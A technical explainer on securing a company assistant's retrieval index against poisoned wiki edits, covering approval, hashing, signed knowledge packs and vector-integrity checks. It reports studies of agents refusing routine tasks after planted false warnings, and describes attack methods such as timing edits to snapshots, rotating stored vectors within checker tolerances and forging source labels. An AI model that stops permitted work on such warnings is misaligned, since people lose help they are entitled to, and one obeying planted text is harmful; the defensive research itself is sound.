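- **Changes after approval.** An author may be able to alter a proposal once a colleague has approved it. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker could add dangerous code just before the change goes in. GitHub can cancel an approval when the content changes.
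- **Approving one's own work.** GitHub can require approval of the latest changes from someone other than the person who submitted them.
- **Administrators.** The rules do not apply to them by default, but the repository's owner can remove this exemption.
- **Automatic checks.** Anyone with write access can mark a check as passed, unless the owner specifies which app must report the result.

Under *Branch protection rules* from UKHSA, a British public health agency, the agency's GitHub repositories must cancel outdated approvals, require approval of the latest changes and prevent people from bypassing review.

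A wiki without built-in approval can achieve something similar with a staging copy. Employees edit the live wiki, while a program copies approved versions into a second store, which is the only source for the index. An edit such as a new phone number appears on the wiki at once but reaches the assistant only after approval. The program must copy the exact version that the reviewer approved. If it copied the page's current text instead, an attacker could change the page between approval and copying. The assistant also must not have a separate tool for searching the live wiki.

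### Delays, insiders and open sources

Approval takes time. On Wikipedia, reviewers typically deal with pending changes within several hours. If the company's employees make 40 edits a day and each takes five minutes to review, reviewing takes three hours and 20 minutes a day. Until an edit is approved, the assistant keeps using the old text, which could be dangerous if the edit corrects a wrong pressure limit. One solution is to let editors remove a page from the index immediately and require approval only to add text. An attacker could abuse this to hide pages, but would still need approval to add instructions.

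A company could also delay every edit for a fixed period without reviewing it. With a 48-hour delay, version 42 would have entered the index on Wednesday at 10:00 and stayed there for six hours instead of 54, if somebody still noticed it at 16:00. But if the discovery depended on a strange answer from the assistant, it would have come later.

Requiring a second person to approve edits protects against one dishonest employee or one hijacked account. It fails if two insiders cooperate, if the attacker controls both accounts, or if an administrator can skip the process. It also fails if the approver misses the planted text. Wikipedia's protection policy recommends semi-protection over pending changes for articles whose problems are hard for reviewers to detect, such as plausible misinformation.

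A support desk cannot restrict tickets to trusted authors, and a company cannot control edits to public websites. The company can keep material from these sources in a separate index and withhold it from agents that can send messages or change files. When a ticket contains something worth keeping, an employee can write it up as a wiki page that goes through approval. For a public web page, the company can index an approved copy instead of fetching the latest version each time.

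### Which restrictions would have stopped version 42

The attacker had hijacked an ordinary editor's account, so restrictions on programs or newcomers would not have helped:

| Restriction | Would it have kept version 42 out of the index? |
|---|---|
| Read-only access for the assistant | No. The attacker used an employee's account. |
| Minimum account age or number of edits | No, if the employee was an established editor. |
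| Ten editors instead of 200 | Only if the hijacked account was not one of the ten. |
| Permission to add pages but not change them | Yes, but the attacker could have added a new page instead. |
| Pending changes as Wikipedia uses them | No. An established user's edit would have appeared immediately. |
| Second-person approval of every edit | Yes, if the approver was honest and noticed the instructions. |
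| Staging copy of approved versions | Yes, on the same condition. The index would have kept version 41. |

Read-only access would still have limited the damage, since the planted text could not have made the assistant copy it into other wiki pages.

Even with an approval step, the attacker's text could have got in through version 43. An approver who compared it only with version 42 would have seen just one change, the correct phone number. The approver has to compare version 43 with version 41, the last approved version, to see that it also contains the attacker's instructions.

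## Version records and signed releases

To compare version 43 with the last approved text, an approver has to know which version was approved last and be sure that nobody has altered the stored copy since. A version record provides this information by storing what a document contained at one time, who changed it, when, and who approved it. These records also help where filters work poorly. Xu and colleagues observe that planted text increasingly reads like the rest of a collection, and they recommend that defences rely less on spotting odd wording and more on checking provenance, the recorded origin of a text.

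### What a version record should hold

For version 41 of the maintenance page, a useful record would have these fields:

| Field | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the exact text (a fixed-length fingerprint) | Check whether a copy is identical to the approved text |
| Previous version and its hash | Put versions in order and see what the approver compared |
| Author's account | Find other edits from the same account |
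| Approver's account | Tell approved versions from merely saved ones |
| Times of saving and approval | Work out which answers could have used the text |
| Parser version | Extract the same text from the page again |
| Embedding model version | Recompute the vectors, or refuse an index built with another model |

Existing formats cover parts of this. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling the documents that AI agents read, ties each version's hash to its version number, editor and edit time, but not to an approver. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), on AI software packages, describes a manifest that lists files or chunks with their hashes and also gives the parent version and build time. For RAG, *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) recommends adding the embedding model, the settings for splitting and indexing the text,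 the origin of the sources, and any data used to set score thresholds.

The operator should hash the extracted text as well as the page, because the model receives only the extracted text and two parsers may treat a hidden comment differently. Some formats put content into a standard form before hashing it, so that trivial differences such as the order of fields do not change the hash. This is risky for retrieved text because a clean page and a page with hidden instructions could have the same hash if the standard form leaves out invisible characters that the model would still receive.

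### What hashes, signatures and logs prove

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a 256-bit value. Identical texts always give the same value, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different texts share one. If a page's hash equals the recorded hash, the page is the same text that somebody hashed earlier. The match does not show who wrote the text or whether anyone approved it. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a tool for running language models locally and reproducibly, notes that the comparison is only as secure as the way its user obtained the expected hash. An attacker who can edit both the page and its recorded hash can replace both so that they still match.

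A keyed hash, usually HMAC, adds a secret key to the calculation. An attacker who changes the text cannot compute the matching value without the key. But anyone who can check a keyed hash can also create one, so the hash does not show which key holder created it.

Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply keyed hashes to a RAG index. For each public entry *i*, with text Cᵢ and vector Eᵢ, their system stores

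HMAC(K, Eᵢ, Cᵢ),

where K is the administrator's key. The system recomputes this value when it initialises a user, and if the two differ, it treats the entry as tampered and rolls it back. Zhou and colleagues tested eight poisoning methods on four datasets and report a success rate of 0% for all of them.

That result depends on what the attacker can do. The paper's security analysis assumes an attacker who can reach only the stored data, while trusted hardware protects the keys. Version 42 would arrive through the company's normal pipeline, so the program that holds the key would compute a valid keyed hash for it. The formula also has no version number, so an outdated entry would pass if an attacker restored it with its old hash. The check happens at initialisation, so a later change could go unnoticed until the next check. Automatic rollback also requires a rule for choosing which version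 to restore.

A signer makes digital signatures with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check signatures but not make them. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed these exact bytes. It does not show that the text is true or harmless, that it is the newest version, or that the key's rightful owner made the signature. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) notes that a valid signature also does not show that a stored vector matches its text.

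Hash chains protect the order of a history as well as its contents. Leaving out separators, *ContextNest* computes a chain hash for version *n* as

cₙ = SHA-256(cₙ₋₁ ‖ hₙ ‖ n ‖ editorₙ ‖ timeₙ),

where hₙ is the hash of the version's content. Each chain hash depends on the one before it, so changing the record of version 41 makes the chain hashes of versions 41, 42 and 43 wrong. Someone who can rewrite every record can recompute them all. The operator should therefore keep a copy of the latest chain hash somewhere else. That copy would also reveal the deletion of the newest entries, which otherwise leaves a shorter but valid chain.

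Designs differ in what their chains cover. Zhou and colleagues also link users' private entries in a chain, but each entry holds a hash of a decryption key. As they describe it, checking that hash would not reveal a change to the encrypted text.

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. If several parties keep copies of its latest state, the operator cannot secretly rewrite the log or show different histories to different people. On the company's wiki, a chain or log would preserve version 42 for an investigator but would not keep its text out of the index.

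### When the index serves a text that nobody approved

The company's reviewer had approved version 41, but the synchronisation program fetched the live page, which was version 42. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which something changes after it is checked but before it is used.

Before RAG became common, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) examined a similar problem in the Wikipedia snapshots that many developers use to train language models. Wikipedia's editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. An attacker who can predict when that will happen only has to make an edit that survives until then.

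The prediction turned out to be easy. English Wikipedia made a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, and several programs each copied their share of the articles in numerical order over nearly a day. The order and speed hardly changed from one snapshot to the next. The copying time of article *i* was therefore roughly

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev),

where t₀ is the start of the current snapshot and "prev" marks the previous one. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the time that the researchers later reconstructed, and the reconstruction itself was uncertain by about as much again. An attacker could thus aim to within an hour on average, and about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour.

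Carlini and colleagues combined these figures article by article and estimated that at least 6.5% of malicious edits would have entered the English snapshot. Zou and colleagues cite this estimate. Among the other language editions in the study, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. The team calculated all this from past records and made no edits. They expect that bans and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker from reaching such rates across the whole encyclopedia. However, someone targeting a few articles could try again after each reversion.

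A company's synchronisation program also takes snapshots. If it runs every day at 10:00, an attacker could save planted text to a wiki page at 09:59 and restore the old text at 10:01. Anyone who opened the page that afternoon would find it clean, but the assistant would keep using the planted text until the next run.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, so an attacker would have to keep an edit in place for much longer. It could also hold each snapshot for a while and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. On English Wikipedia, extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of reverted vandalism from 50% to 90%. A company wiki has far fewer people watching it, so they would probably catch a smaller share of bad edits in the same time.

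### Pinning retrieval to the approved text

Pinning removes the dependence on timing. The assistant uses a page only in the version whose hash an approver has accepted:

1. When a reviewer approves version 41, the approval software stores the hash of that text as the page's approved hash.
2. The synchronisation program fetches the page and computes its hash. If the hash differs from the approved one, the program leaves the existing chunks in place.
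3. After indexing an approved version, the program writes the hash of each chunk into a manifest and removes the hashes of the version that it replaces.
4. When a search returns a chunk, the software hashes the chunk's text and discards it if the current manifest does not include that hash.

Under this scheme, version 42 never enters the index, however the attacker times it. The last step also catches text changed or added directly in the index, because nobody approved those chunks. If the company's 1,000 pages produce 8,000 chunks, their SHA-256 hashes take up only about 256 kilobytes.

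The manifest and the approved hashes need the strictest protection in the system because an attacker who can write to them can approve anything. This is a reason to sign them.

Pinning makes the assistant's information older. The average number of edits waiting for approval equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the average wait in days. With 40 edits a day and an average wait of six hours, an average of 10 edits are waiting, so at most 1% of the 1,000 pages are out of date. With an average wait of two days, 80 edits are waiting and up to 8% of the pages are out of date. These will tend to be the pages that employees edit most, and they may also be the ones technicians most need. In the example, the correct phone number in version 43 has to wait until somebody removes the attacker's instructions and submits a clean version.

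A pinned hash can fail much more often for material from outside the company. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and Carlini and colleagues suggested publishing a hash of each image so that users could detect replacements. They compared images from a 2018 download of one dataset with the files at the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Strict checking would discard about 62% of the available images, including any that a website had only resized or saved in another format.

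A looser comparison would keep more images, but an attacker could adjust a malicious image until it passed. It would be no safer for text, since one planted sentence changes a long page very little. If the company stores the approved text of an outside page along with its hash, the assistant can keep using that copy after the website changes, although the copy will gradually become outdated.

Hashes also help only if a program checks them. Two older face-image datasets in the study already published hashes. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that verified the hashes. For one of those two scripts, the user had to run the check separately.

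### Signed updates on a Raspberry Pi

A company can sign each approved collection as a release, as software makers sign updates. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested this for assistants without a network connection, such as those on ships or at remote industrial sites. Each update is a knowledge pack containing documents, a search index and a signed manifest of SHA-256 hashes. They ran three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. The pack held 950 passages from a standard question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia.

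Computing the vectors for these passages on the device took 28.8 minutes, whereas checking the signature and hashes took a median of 4.4 milliseconds. It therefore makes sense for a publisher to build and sign packs elsewhere and for the device only to verify them. Verification was fast partly because the pack was small and already in the device's memory when timing began.

The researchers then compared two verifiers. The basic one accepted a pack if any key on the device's list had signed it and all the file hashes matched. The layered one added four requirements:

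- **Key binding.** The signature must match the particular key named in the manifest, and that key must not have been revoked.
- **Sequence number.** It must be higher than that of the installed pack.
- **Expiry.** The pack's expiry time must not have passed.
- **Compatibility.** The pack must suit the embedding model on the device.

Both verifiers accepted a valid newer pack. They differed on six of the nine invalid ones:

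| Invalid update | Basic verifier | Layered verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Older pack (rollback) | Accepted | Rejected: sequence number not newer |
| Current pack issued again (replay) | Accepted | Rejected: sequence number not newer |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected: expired |
| Pack for a different embedding model | Accepted | Rejected: incompatible |
| Signature from a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected: key revoked |
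| Signature from a revoked key, with the current key named in the manifest | Accepted | Rejected: signature does not match the named key |
| Signature from an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Altered passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |

The extra checks took almost no time. On the valid pack, the layered verifier took a median of 4.55 milliseconds and the basic one took 4.53.

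Rollback attacks are especially relevant to a company that has just removed a planted instruction. The Update Framework, a project that designs protections for software updates, defines a rollback attack on its *Security* page as presenting a client with files older than those it has already seen. If an earlier signed release contained version 42, which held the planted instruction, its signature is still valid after the cleanup. Without a sequence number, anyone who can deliver old files to the assistant can bring the attack back.

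If an attacker blocks all new releases, the assistant keeps using an old one and cannot use sequence numbers to distinguish the attack from a period without updates. An expiry time eventually exposes the problem, but only if the device's clock is right. *RFC 9124* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, 2022), a guide to signed updates for small connected devices, therefore requires a format to support sequence numbers but leaves expiry times optional. The Update Framework also warns of attackers who set a version number extremely high, so that every genuine update afterwards looks like a rollback.

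The layered verifier had a serious flaw at first. It accepted a signature from any key on its list, but checked for revocation only the key named in the manifest. Someone with a revoked key could therefore sign a pack, name the current key in the manifest and pass both checks. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the flaw during review, corrected it, added this attack to the tests and reran them all. Each check was reasonable alone, but an implementation can easily undo a sound design by applying such checks to different keys.

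The same team designed the verifier and chose the attacks, and both researchers work for a company that develops commercial software in this area. Their tests show that the layered verifier rejects nine particular packs, not that it is secure in general. The researchers list several conditions they did not test. For instance, an attacker must not be able to reset the stored sequence number, and updates to the list of revoked keys must be authenticated separately. The device must also load the same bytes it has just verified, or an attacker could again change the pack between checking and use.

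### A valid signature on false text

The study's most important negative result came from a pack that broke none of these rules. The researchers chose 30 questions that the middle-sized model (3 billion parameters) had answered correctly. For each question, they wrote five short passages that restated it and asserted a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the original 950, gave the pack a newer sequence number and signed it with the publisher's current key.

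Both verifiers accepted the pack. The search returned planted passages for all 30 questions, and they filled an average of 2.9 of the three places in the prompt. Correct answers fell from 30 to 0. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave some other answer to one. The refusals were a loss of service, which operators might notice sooner than confident wrong answers.

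Checks made while the assistant was answering hardly helped. One blocked an answer if the best passage scored below 0.50 for similarity to the question, but the planted passages averaged 0.80 because they repeated the question. The average for answerable questions in the clean pack was 0.60. Two further checks searched the retrieved passages for the answer's wording and used a small model to judge whether those passages supported the answer. Together they reduced successful attacks only from 14 to 13, because the planted passages did support the planted answers.

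This experiment tested false facts, not instructions. Planted instructions would pass a signature check just as easily, because the check does not examine what the text means, but the results do not show how often a model would follow them. The attack was also much larger than one edited page, increasing the collection by almost 16%. The researchers acknowledge that a human curator might have noticed the passages' regular pattern.

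Feretzakis and Papaspyridis conclude that publishers must establish trust in the content before they sign it, so it matters who signs and when. If the company's synchronisation program signs every page it copies, version 42 has a valid signature by Monday at 10:00. If approvers instead sign the hash of the exact text they reviewed, and the program includes only those versions in a release, version 42 gets a valid signature only if an approver misses the instructions or an attacker obtains an approver's key.

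The Update Framework recommends planning for stolen keys by replacing them quickly, requiring several signatures, and giving little authority to any key that a program uses automatically. *Signed but Steerable* describes a knowledge pack that applies this by letting one key add chunks but requiring signatures from several editors to change existing ones. Under that rule, an attacker with a single editor's key could not alter the approved maintenance page.

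## Checking that the search index matches the approved text

The pinning scheme hashes each chunk's text, but the search ranks chunks by their stored vectors. Someone who can write to the index can therefore change which pages the assistant finds by altering the vectors, and every text hash will still match.

Suppose the company's wiki has an approved, accurate page about a retired pump, which had a higher pressure limit than its replacement. An attacker with the index administrator's password replaces the page's vector in the search index with one close to the vectors of questions that technicians ask about the current pump. The assistant now finds the old limit when they ask for the new one. A reviewer who reads every edit to the wiki sees nothing unusual because the page's text hasn't changed.

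*Signed but Steerable*, by the researchers who ran the Raspberry Pi tests, examines how to check a search index against the approved text. A checker can recompute each vector from the approved text and compare it with the stored one, but the two rarely match exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and with how many texts the software processes together. At ordinary precision, the differences ranged from about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ per coordinate. With a faster 8-bit method, they reached 0.03 depending on which other texts were in the same batch. A checker may therefore accept any stored vector whose cosine similarity to the recomputed one is at least some tolerance τ.

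### The margin law

The tolerance gives an attacker room to move vectors, and the margin law states how many questions this puts at risk. For a question *q*, let θ_g be the angle between its vector and that of the right passage, and θ_c the angle to the closest other passage. The search ranks passages by angle, smallest first. If the right passage comes first, its lead is the angular margin

m(q) = θ_c − θ_g.

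A checker with tolerance τ accepts any vector within an angle α = arccos τ of the honest one. The attacker's best move is to rotate the rival's vector straight towards the question by α, which reduces its angle to θ_c − α, or to zero if α is larger than θ_c. No accepted vector can get closer, because a rotation by α cannot shorten the angle to the question by more than α. The rival therefore takes first place when θ_c − α < θ_g, which is the same as

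m(q) < arccos τ.

The only exception is a question whose vector is identical to the right passage's, since nothing can rank above that. For a set of questions *Q*, the exposed share is

HR(τ) = (number of questions in *Q* with m(q) < arccos τ) / |Q|.

In an invented example, five questions have margins of 0.5, 1.8, 2.9, 4.0 and 7.5 degrees. A tolerance of 0.999 allows an angle of about 2.56 degrees and exposes the first two questions, or 40%. A tolerance of 0.99 allows about 8.1 degrees and exposes all five. If an attacker can also rotate the right passage's vector away from the question, the available angle doubles, and a tolerance of 0.999 would expose four of the five.

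An operator can calculate this share from honest vectors and a log of real questions, without running an attack. It does not predict damage. It counts the questions that an attacker could hijack one at a time, but not all with a single tampered index. It covers only questions for which the right passage ranks first, which was 70% to 78% of the answerable ones in the largest test. It also concerns the closest rival passage, whereas an attacker usually wants the assistant to find a particular one.

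### What a tolerance exposes in practice

*Signed but Steerable* reports margins for five public collections and two embedding models. The median margin was between 2.1 and 7.4 degrees, so small rotations are often enough. On questions about Wikipedia passages, a tolerance of 0.999 exposed 25% of questions with one model and 17% with the other. These figures apply when the attacker knows the exact question. An attacker who knew only other questions about the same passage could hijack 4.5% and 2.3% of questions, respectively.

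Compression makes the problem much worse. Many vector databases save space by storing an approximate code for each vector. Scalar quantisation rounds every coordinate to one of a fixed number of levels. Product quantisation cuts the vector into pieces and replaces each with the most similar entry in a codebook, a list of typical pieces. Binary storage keeps only whether each coordinate is positive or negative. A checker that compares such a code with a fresh vector has to tolerate the compression error, or it will reject honest data. The table shows the exposure when the tolerance equals the largest honest error:

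| Storage format | Largest honest error | Questions exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| Scalar quantisation, 8 bits | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
| Scalar quantisation, 4 bits | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Binary | 41–47° | 100% |

Some of the exposure at the smallest tolerances is harmless. A tolerance set at ordinary rounding noise exposed up to 5.5% of questions, but mostly because some collections contained two copies of the right document. Without exact duplicates, it exposed at most 1.2% of questions in any collection.

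The researchers also attacked a product-quantisation index of 57,638 financial documents, built with FAISS, a widely used search library. For each of 60 questions, they took an irrelevant document that originally ranked between 11th and 60th and changed its codes to raise its score, staying within the checker's tolerance of 38 degrees. All 60 altered vectors passed the check. The altered document reached first place for 25% of the questions (95% confidence interval 16% to 37%). The margin law gives 100% for this index, but that figure applies to the closest rival, and these documents started further down. A more thorough search for codes might also have succeeded more often.

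A further experiment on the Raspberry Pi measured the effect on answers. The researchers added one chunk to the collection, an editorial note containing an instruction and stating that the requested information was not available. They assumed that this text had passed review. For each of 100 answerable questions, they then gave the note the most favourable vector that the checker would accept:

| Check on vectors | Note among the top three passages | Correct answers |
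|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 75% |
| Tolerance of 0.999 | 2% | 74% |
| Tolerance of 0.904 | 94% | 39% |

The checker needed the looser tolerance, about 25 degrees, to accept nearly all honest vectors from the 8-bit method. Refusals rose from 13% to 50% at that tolerance. The stricter tolerance almost completely stopped this attack because the note was off topic and needed a large rotation. It would protect less against the retired pump's page, which is already close to questions about the current pump.

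### Comparing the codes exactly

Instead of loosening the tolerance to allow for compression, a checker can compress its own vector in the same way and compare the codes. *Signed but Steerable* proposes the following procedure:

1. Recompute the chunk's vector from the approved text and compress it with the index's codebook.
2. Mark a code entry as ambiguous if the recomputed value is so close to the boundary between two codes that rounding noise could tip it either way.
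3. Accept the stored codes only if every entry matches, apart from ambiguous entries, which may have the neighbouring code.
4. Overwrite the stored codes with the recomputed ones.

The second step is necessary because exact matching alone rejects some unaltered vectors. With 8-bit scalar quantisation, it rejected about 1% of them for one embedding model and 9% for the other. After the researchers set a suitable width for the ambiguous zone, the procedure accepted every unaltered vector in their samples on three hardware platforms. It also detected all 60 altered vectors in the FAISS index.

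Coarse compression makes this check easier, although it made the tolerance check useless. It creates few boundaries, so rounding noise rarely pushes a value across one, and product-quantisation codes matched exactly for at least 99.99% of honest vectors. The last step prevents the attacker from choosing between neighbouring codes, which they could otherwise still do, exposing up to 0.16% of questions.

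Comparing the index with the approved text produces a record that an investigator can use. Overwriting everything without this comparison would protect the search equally well, but nobody would learn that someone had tampered with the index.

Recomputing the vectors is the slowest part of the check. With the smaller embedding model, the 57,638 documents took 277 seconds on a laptop's main processor. The larger model took 966 seconds for 5,000 documents, so the company's 8,000 chunks would take about 26 minutes if they were of similar length, which is short enough for a nightly job. On a Raspberry Pi, checking eight chunks a second while the language model was generating answers slowed the model by 23% to 31%.

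The procedure assumes, without checking, that the codebook and embedding settings come from a trusted source, that each code belongs to the right text, and that nobody alters the index after the check. An attacker who controls the codebook can change what every code means. The researchers tested only simple indexes, in which the search examines every vector. Large databases often add a graph of links between similar vectors, which the search follows to save time. An attacker could change these links without changing the codes, and recomputing the vectors would not reveal it, because the text alone does not determine which links should exist.

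### Signing each vector

An approach that needs less computation is to sign each vector when the software creates it and check the signature later. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) proposes a format for this called VectorPin. Each pin contains a hash of the source text, a hash of the vector, the name of the embedding model and the time, all under one digital signature. The checker hashes the stored vector instead of recomputing it from the text, so it needs no tolerance, and any change to the vector breaks the match.

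The checker also reports what kind of mismatch it found. An altered vector may mean an attack, whereas a changed source text may only mean that someone edited the page and the pin is out of date. Wanger recommends checking pins before retrieved text reaches the model, and also checking the whole index on a schedule to catch direct writes and restored backups. An entry that fails should stay out of the search results until the operator reindexes its source.

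Wanger surveyed the documentation of seven vector stores, including Pinecone, Qdrant and FAISS, and found no built-in check of vector integrity in any of them, so operators would have to add one themselves. Detectors that look for statistically unusual vectors are not a good substitute. In tests with several embedding models and collections, two of them did no better than chance at detecting small rotations of the vectors.

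A pin shows that a vector has not changed since somebody signed it, but the vector may have been wrong at that point. Wanger lists the main cases that VectorPin does not catch:

- **A stolen key.** The thief can sign any vector.
- **A bad vector signed at the start.** An attacker who controls the embedding service can have it sign vectors that do not represent their text.
- **Bad text.** Planted instructions get an accurate vector and a valid pin, like any other text.
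- **A copied entry.** A pin still verifies if someone moves it to another collection together with its text and vector. Optional fields can tie it to one record.

A pin, like the keyed hashes of Zhou and colleagues, has no required version field, so it does not prevent rollback. The pin also contains a hash of the full-precision vector. If a database keeps only compressed codes, the checker cannot recover the exact numbers it needs to hash.

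Recomputing each vector from the approved text and comparing it with the stored one catches a bad vector even if its signature is valid. This does not show who wrote the stored vector, and it takes more computation than checking a signature. A company could therefore check signatures on every search and recompute the vectors overnight.

### Descriptions written during indexing

Some indexes also contain text generated during indexing. LightRAG, an open-source RAG system, uses a language model to extract the things each chunk mentions and the relations between them. The model writes a short description of each thing and relation, and LightRAG merges descriptions from different documents. When a user asks a question, LightRAG adds these descriptions to the prompt along with the retrieved chunks.

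*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested whether a manifest protects such a system. The collection held two volumes of official UK building guidance, which LightRAG turned into 850 chunks and 22,751 relations. In the knowledge corruption attack, five planted passages for each of 72 questions made a false claim about when a rule applied. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal.

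The defence compared the source of each retrieved chunk with a manifest of approved documents and their hashes, and pushed chunks from unlisted documents out of the results. It ran when a user asked a question, after LightRAG had indexed everything.

| Measure | No defence | Manifest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Planted passages cited in answers | 96.9% | 0% |
| Successful attacks | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| Correct answers to attacked questions | 42.1% | 85.7% |
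| Correct answers to other questions | 89.7% | 92.3% |

The filter blocked all the planted chunks, yet five of the 216 answers still contained the attacker's value. None of the five cited a planted passage. To find how the value reached the answers, He's thesis examined the full prompt for two such questions, three times each, using a later run. The false claim appeared among the graph descriptions all six times and never among the chunks. LightRAG had written these descriptions from the planted passages during indexing without recording which document they came from, so the filter could not remove them.

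Two prompts are too few to show how often this happens. The experiment also covers only one system, one language model and a small collection, and the same person wrote the questions and analysed the results. The filter's settings also mattered, since a variant that compared results from a different graph search lost 32 percentage points of accuracy on the unattacked collection. But the route follows from LightRAG's design, and planted instructions could take it too if they survived the rewriting, though the thesis did not test this.

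One version also checked the answers, using a small model that withheld any answer it could not confirm from the cited sources. Successful attacks fell to zero, but the system refused 77% of the attacked questions and answered only 32% of the others correctly.

Filtering by manifest also withholds legitimate documents that nobody has registered yet. He's thesis tested this by adding a genuine 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance and asking 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered three correctly without the amendment, 16 when it was indexed and registered in the manifest, and 17 when it was indexed but not registered. The filter withheld the unregistered amendment's chunks as intended, but the new wording still reached the model through the graph descriptions, as the planted claims had. If the operator closed that route and still forgot to register the amendment, the number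 of correct answers would probably fall back towards three.

The thesis therefore recommends enforcing approval before indexing and admitting official amendments through an authenticated, logged process. The pinning scheme does this in its second step, which keeps version 42 away from any program that might summarise it. Its fourth step, which checks chunks after a search, would not be enough on its own in a system like LightRAG.

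The descriptions also need their own records, because a language model may word a description differently each time, so a checker cannot recompute it as it can a vector. The indexing software can instead store a hash of each description with the hashes of all the chunks it was generated from. The assistant should use a description only if the current manifest lists all of those chunks. A single unapproved chunk therefore blocks a description merged from ten, and the software then has to write a new one from the other nine.

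## Using source identity while the model works

When a chunk matches the manifest, the software can look up who wrote and who approved that version of the page. This information is the chunk's source identity. The software can give it to the model and let the model judge the passage, or keep it outside the model and use it to decide which actions to allow.

### Carrying the record into the session

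Both uses need a link between the chunk and its version record. Storing a page identifier and a version number with each chunk is enough. When a search returns the chunk, the software fetches the record and keeps the author, approver and approval time with the chunk for the rest of the session. On the company's wiki, a chunk from version 41 would arrive with its reviewer's name, while one from version 42 would list no approver and name as its author the employee whose account the attacker hijacked.

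The software should look up the trust level during each search instead of storing it in the index. If the company learns that someone has hijacked an account, it can change one entry in its list of accounts, and the software will treat that account's text as untrusted in every later search. Trust levels copied onto 8,000 chunks would stay wrong until somebody updated the index.

Source identity can also affect which passages the search returns. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) assigns each type of source a reliability value and multiplies a document's similarity score by that value. With invented values of 1 for wiki pages and 0.5 for tickets, a ticket that scored 0.84 would drop to 0.42 and rank below a wiki page at 0.76. The paper tests only cases in which metadata reveals the low-credibility documents. Weighting by source type would not lower version 42's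 rank, because it has the same type as every other wiki page, but weighting by approval would.

### Telling the model where a passage came from

Credibility labels can help a model, but many attacks still succeed. J. Liang and colleagues designed GRAGPoison, an attack described in *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) that plants false relations in the graph that some RAG systems build from their documents. According to He's thesis, when they added a credibility label to each entry in the collection, the attack's success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. The thesis attributes the remaining successes to the search still returning the labelled text, which the model can still treat as true.

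Planted text can also contain claims about its own authority. GRAGPoison's texts present the false relation as a later development that replaces the true one. When the researchers removed the claim about timing, the attack's success rate fell by an average of 18.3%, more than for any other element they removed. In his own small test, He planted fabricated notices of amendments to building guidance, and all 18 answers repeated them. A company's notes about a page therefore compete with any claims in the page about its own authority.

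Attackers can also exploit a model's caution. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted false warnings in material that agents read during legitimate tasks, such as a notice that a document was on hold and nobody should send it. The right response was to check if necessary and then finish the task. The table shows how often an agent completed a task without the warning but failed it with the warning, over 51 tasks:

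| Model | Original prompt | Prompt urging caution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

An operator who tries to prevent prompt injection by telling the assistant to stop at any sign of risk may make this attack much easier. One warning planted on the company's wiki could stop the assistant from helping with a routine repair.

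Xiao then tagged records with the trust level of their source and told the agents to check low-trust warnings against official records before stopping. On 15 document-analysis tasks that contained false warnings, the agents completed the following shares:

| Model | Original prompt | Prompt urging caution | Tags and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
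| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |

Most of this improvement only reverses the harm done by the cautious prompt. Compared with the original prompt, the gain was 20 percentage points for DeepSeek, about six for GPT-5.4 and none for Gemini. In a second set of 16 publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini did slightly worse with tags than with the original prompt, by only one or two tasks. The experiment also introduced the tags and the checking instruction together, so it does not show how much the tags contributed.

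A low-trust source can also be right. A stranger's ticket may report a real fault, and an assistant that ignores it could cause harm. Xiao included a control in which a low-trust note correctly pointed out personal data in the file. With tags, some models leaked such data more often and others less often, but each comparison used only seven tasks, so the differences are weak evidence.

### Notes that an attacker can imitate

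If the software puts a label above each passage naming its approver, an attacker can write a similar label inside the wiki page so that the text below it appears to the model to come from an approved source. Developers can make imitation harder by generating labels only from version records and removing anything that resembles a label from retrieved text. They can also enclose each passage in markers containing a new random value for every request, which an attacker cannot predict. But these measures don't guarantee that the model will interpret the markers correctly.

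In Xiao's document-analysis tasks, forging the tags made little difference. The refusal rate stayed at 0% for DeepSeek, fell from 27% to 20% for GPT-5.4 and rose from 0% to 7% for Gemini. However, the test was easy for the agents because the official records still showed the documents as approved, and the planted warning still contained a statement that it was unverified, which a real attacker would leave out.

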